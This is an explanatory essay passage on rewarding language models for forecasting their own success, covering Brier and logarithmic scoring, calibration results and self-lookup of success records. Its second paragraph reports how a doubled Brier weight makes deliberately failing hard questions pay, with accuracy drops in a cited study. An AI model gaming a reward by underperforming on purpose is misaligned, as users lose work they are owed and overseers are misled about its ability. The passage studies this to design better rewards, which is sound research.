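With an honest forecast, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so a better attempt always has a higher expected reward. Forecasting the true probability maximises the expected reward, and forecasting 20 points too high lowers it as much as forecasting 20 points too low. A model therefore can't gain by consistently understating or overstating its chances of success.

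The weights matter, however. If the Brier part counts double, the expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. Failing on purpose with a forecast of 0% gives a reward of zero, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions than by trying them. Tan and colleagues tested this version on questions from which they had removed some of the supporting text. Training for correct answers alone gave 63% accuracy on the easy questions and 21% on the hard ones, while training with the doubled weight gave 53% and 10%. The doubled weight did almost no harm on one set of maths problems, but on another the model got nearly everything wrong. An image system trained with such a reward might stop trying to draw flat islands, and its claim that it can't draw them would then be true.

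Another solution is to settle the answer before the model makes its forecast. In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), a model states its confidence in an answer it has already given, and a logarithmic score rewards only the stated confidence. A developer of an image system could similarly fix the prompts, draw and grade the maps in advance, and train the text model only to forecast the results. The text model then couldn't improve its score by writing a bad prompt.

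These methods have so far improved calibration more than discrimination. On a set of questions that require combining several passages, models trained with the reward used by Damani and colleagues had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for models trained for correctness alone. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, and accuracy hardly changed. On unfamiliar kinds of question, ECE was still 0.21, compared with 0.46 for models trained for correctness alone. The models also stated their confidence after working out an answer, which is easier than forecasting success beforehand.

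Hathidara comes closer to a real forecast, because the confidence at each step is about the outcome of the whole task. Training a 7-billion-parameter model in a text-based simulation of household tasks cut its ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without any loss of success, but raised its AUROC over the first three steps by only 0.05 to 0.10. The trained model could identify from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Training a text model on graded maps would probably have a similar result. The model might learn that islands usually come out tilted without being able to predict whether the next one will.

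Training may not be necessary. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a system able to look up its own behavioural record could make accurate statements about itself without introspection. In an image system, this record could be a table of recent success rates for different kinds of map, which the text model consults before it accepts or declines a request. Its forecasts wouldn't demonstrate privileged self-knowledge, but the user would get a realistic estimate, and the developer could replace the table as soon as a new generator came out.
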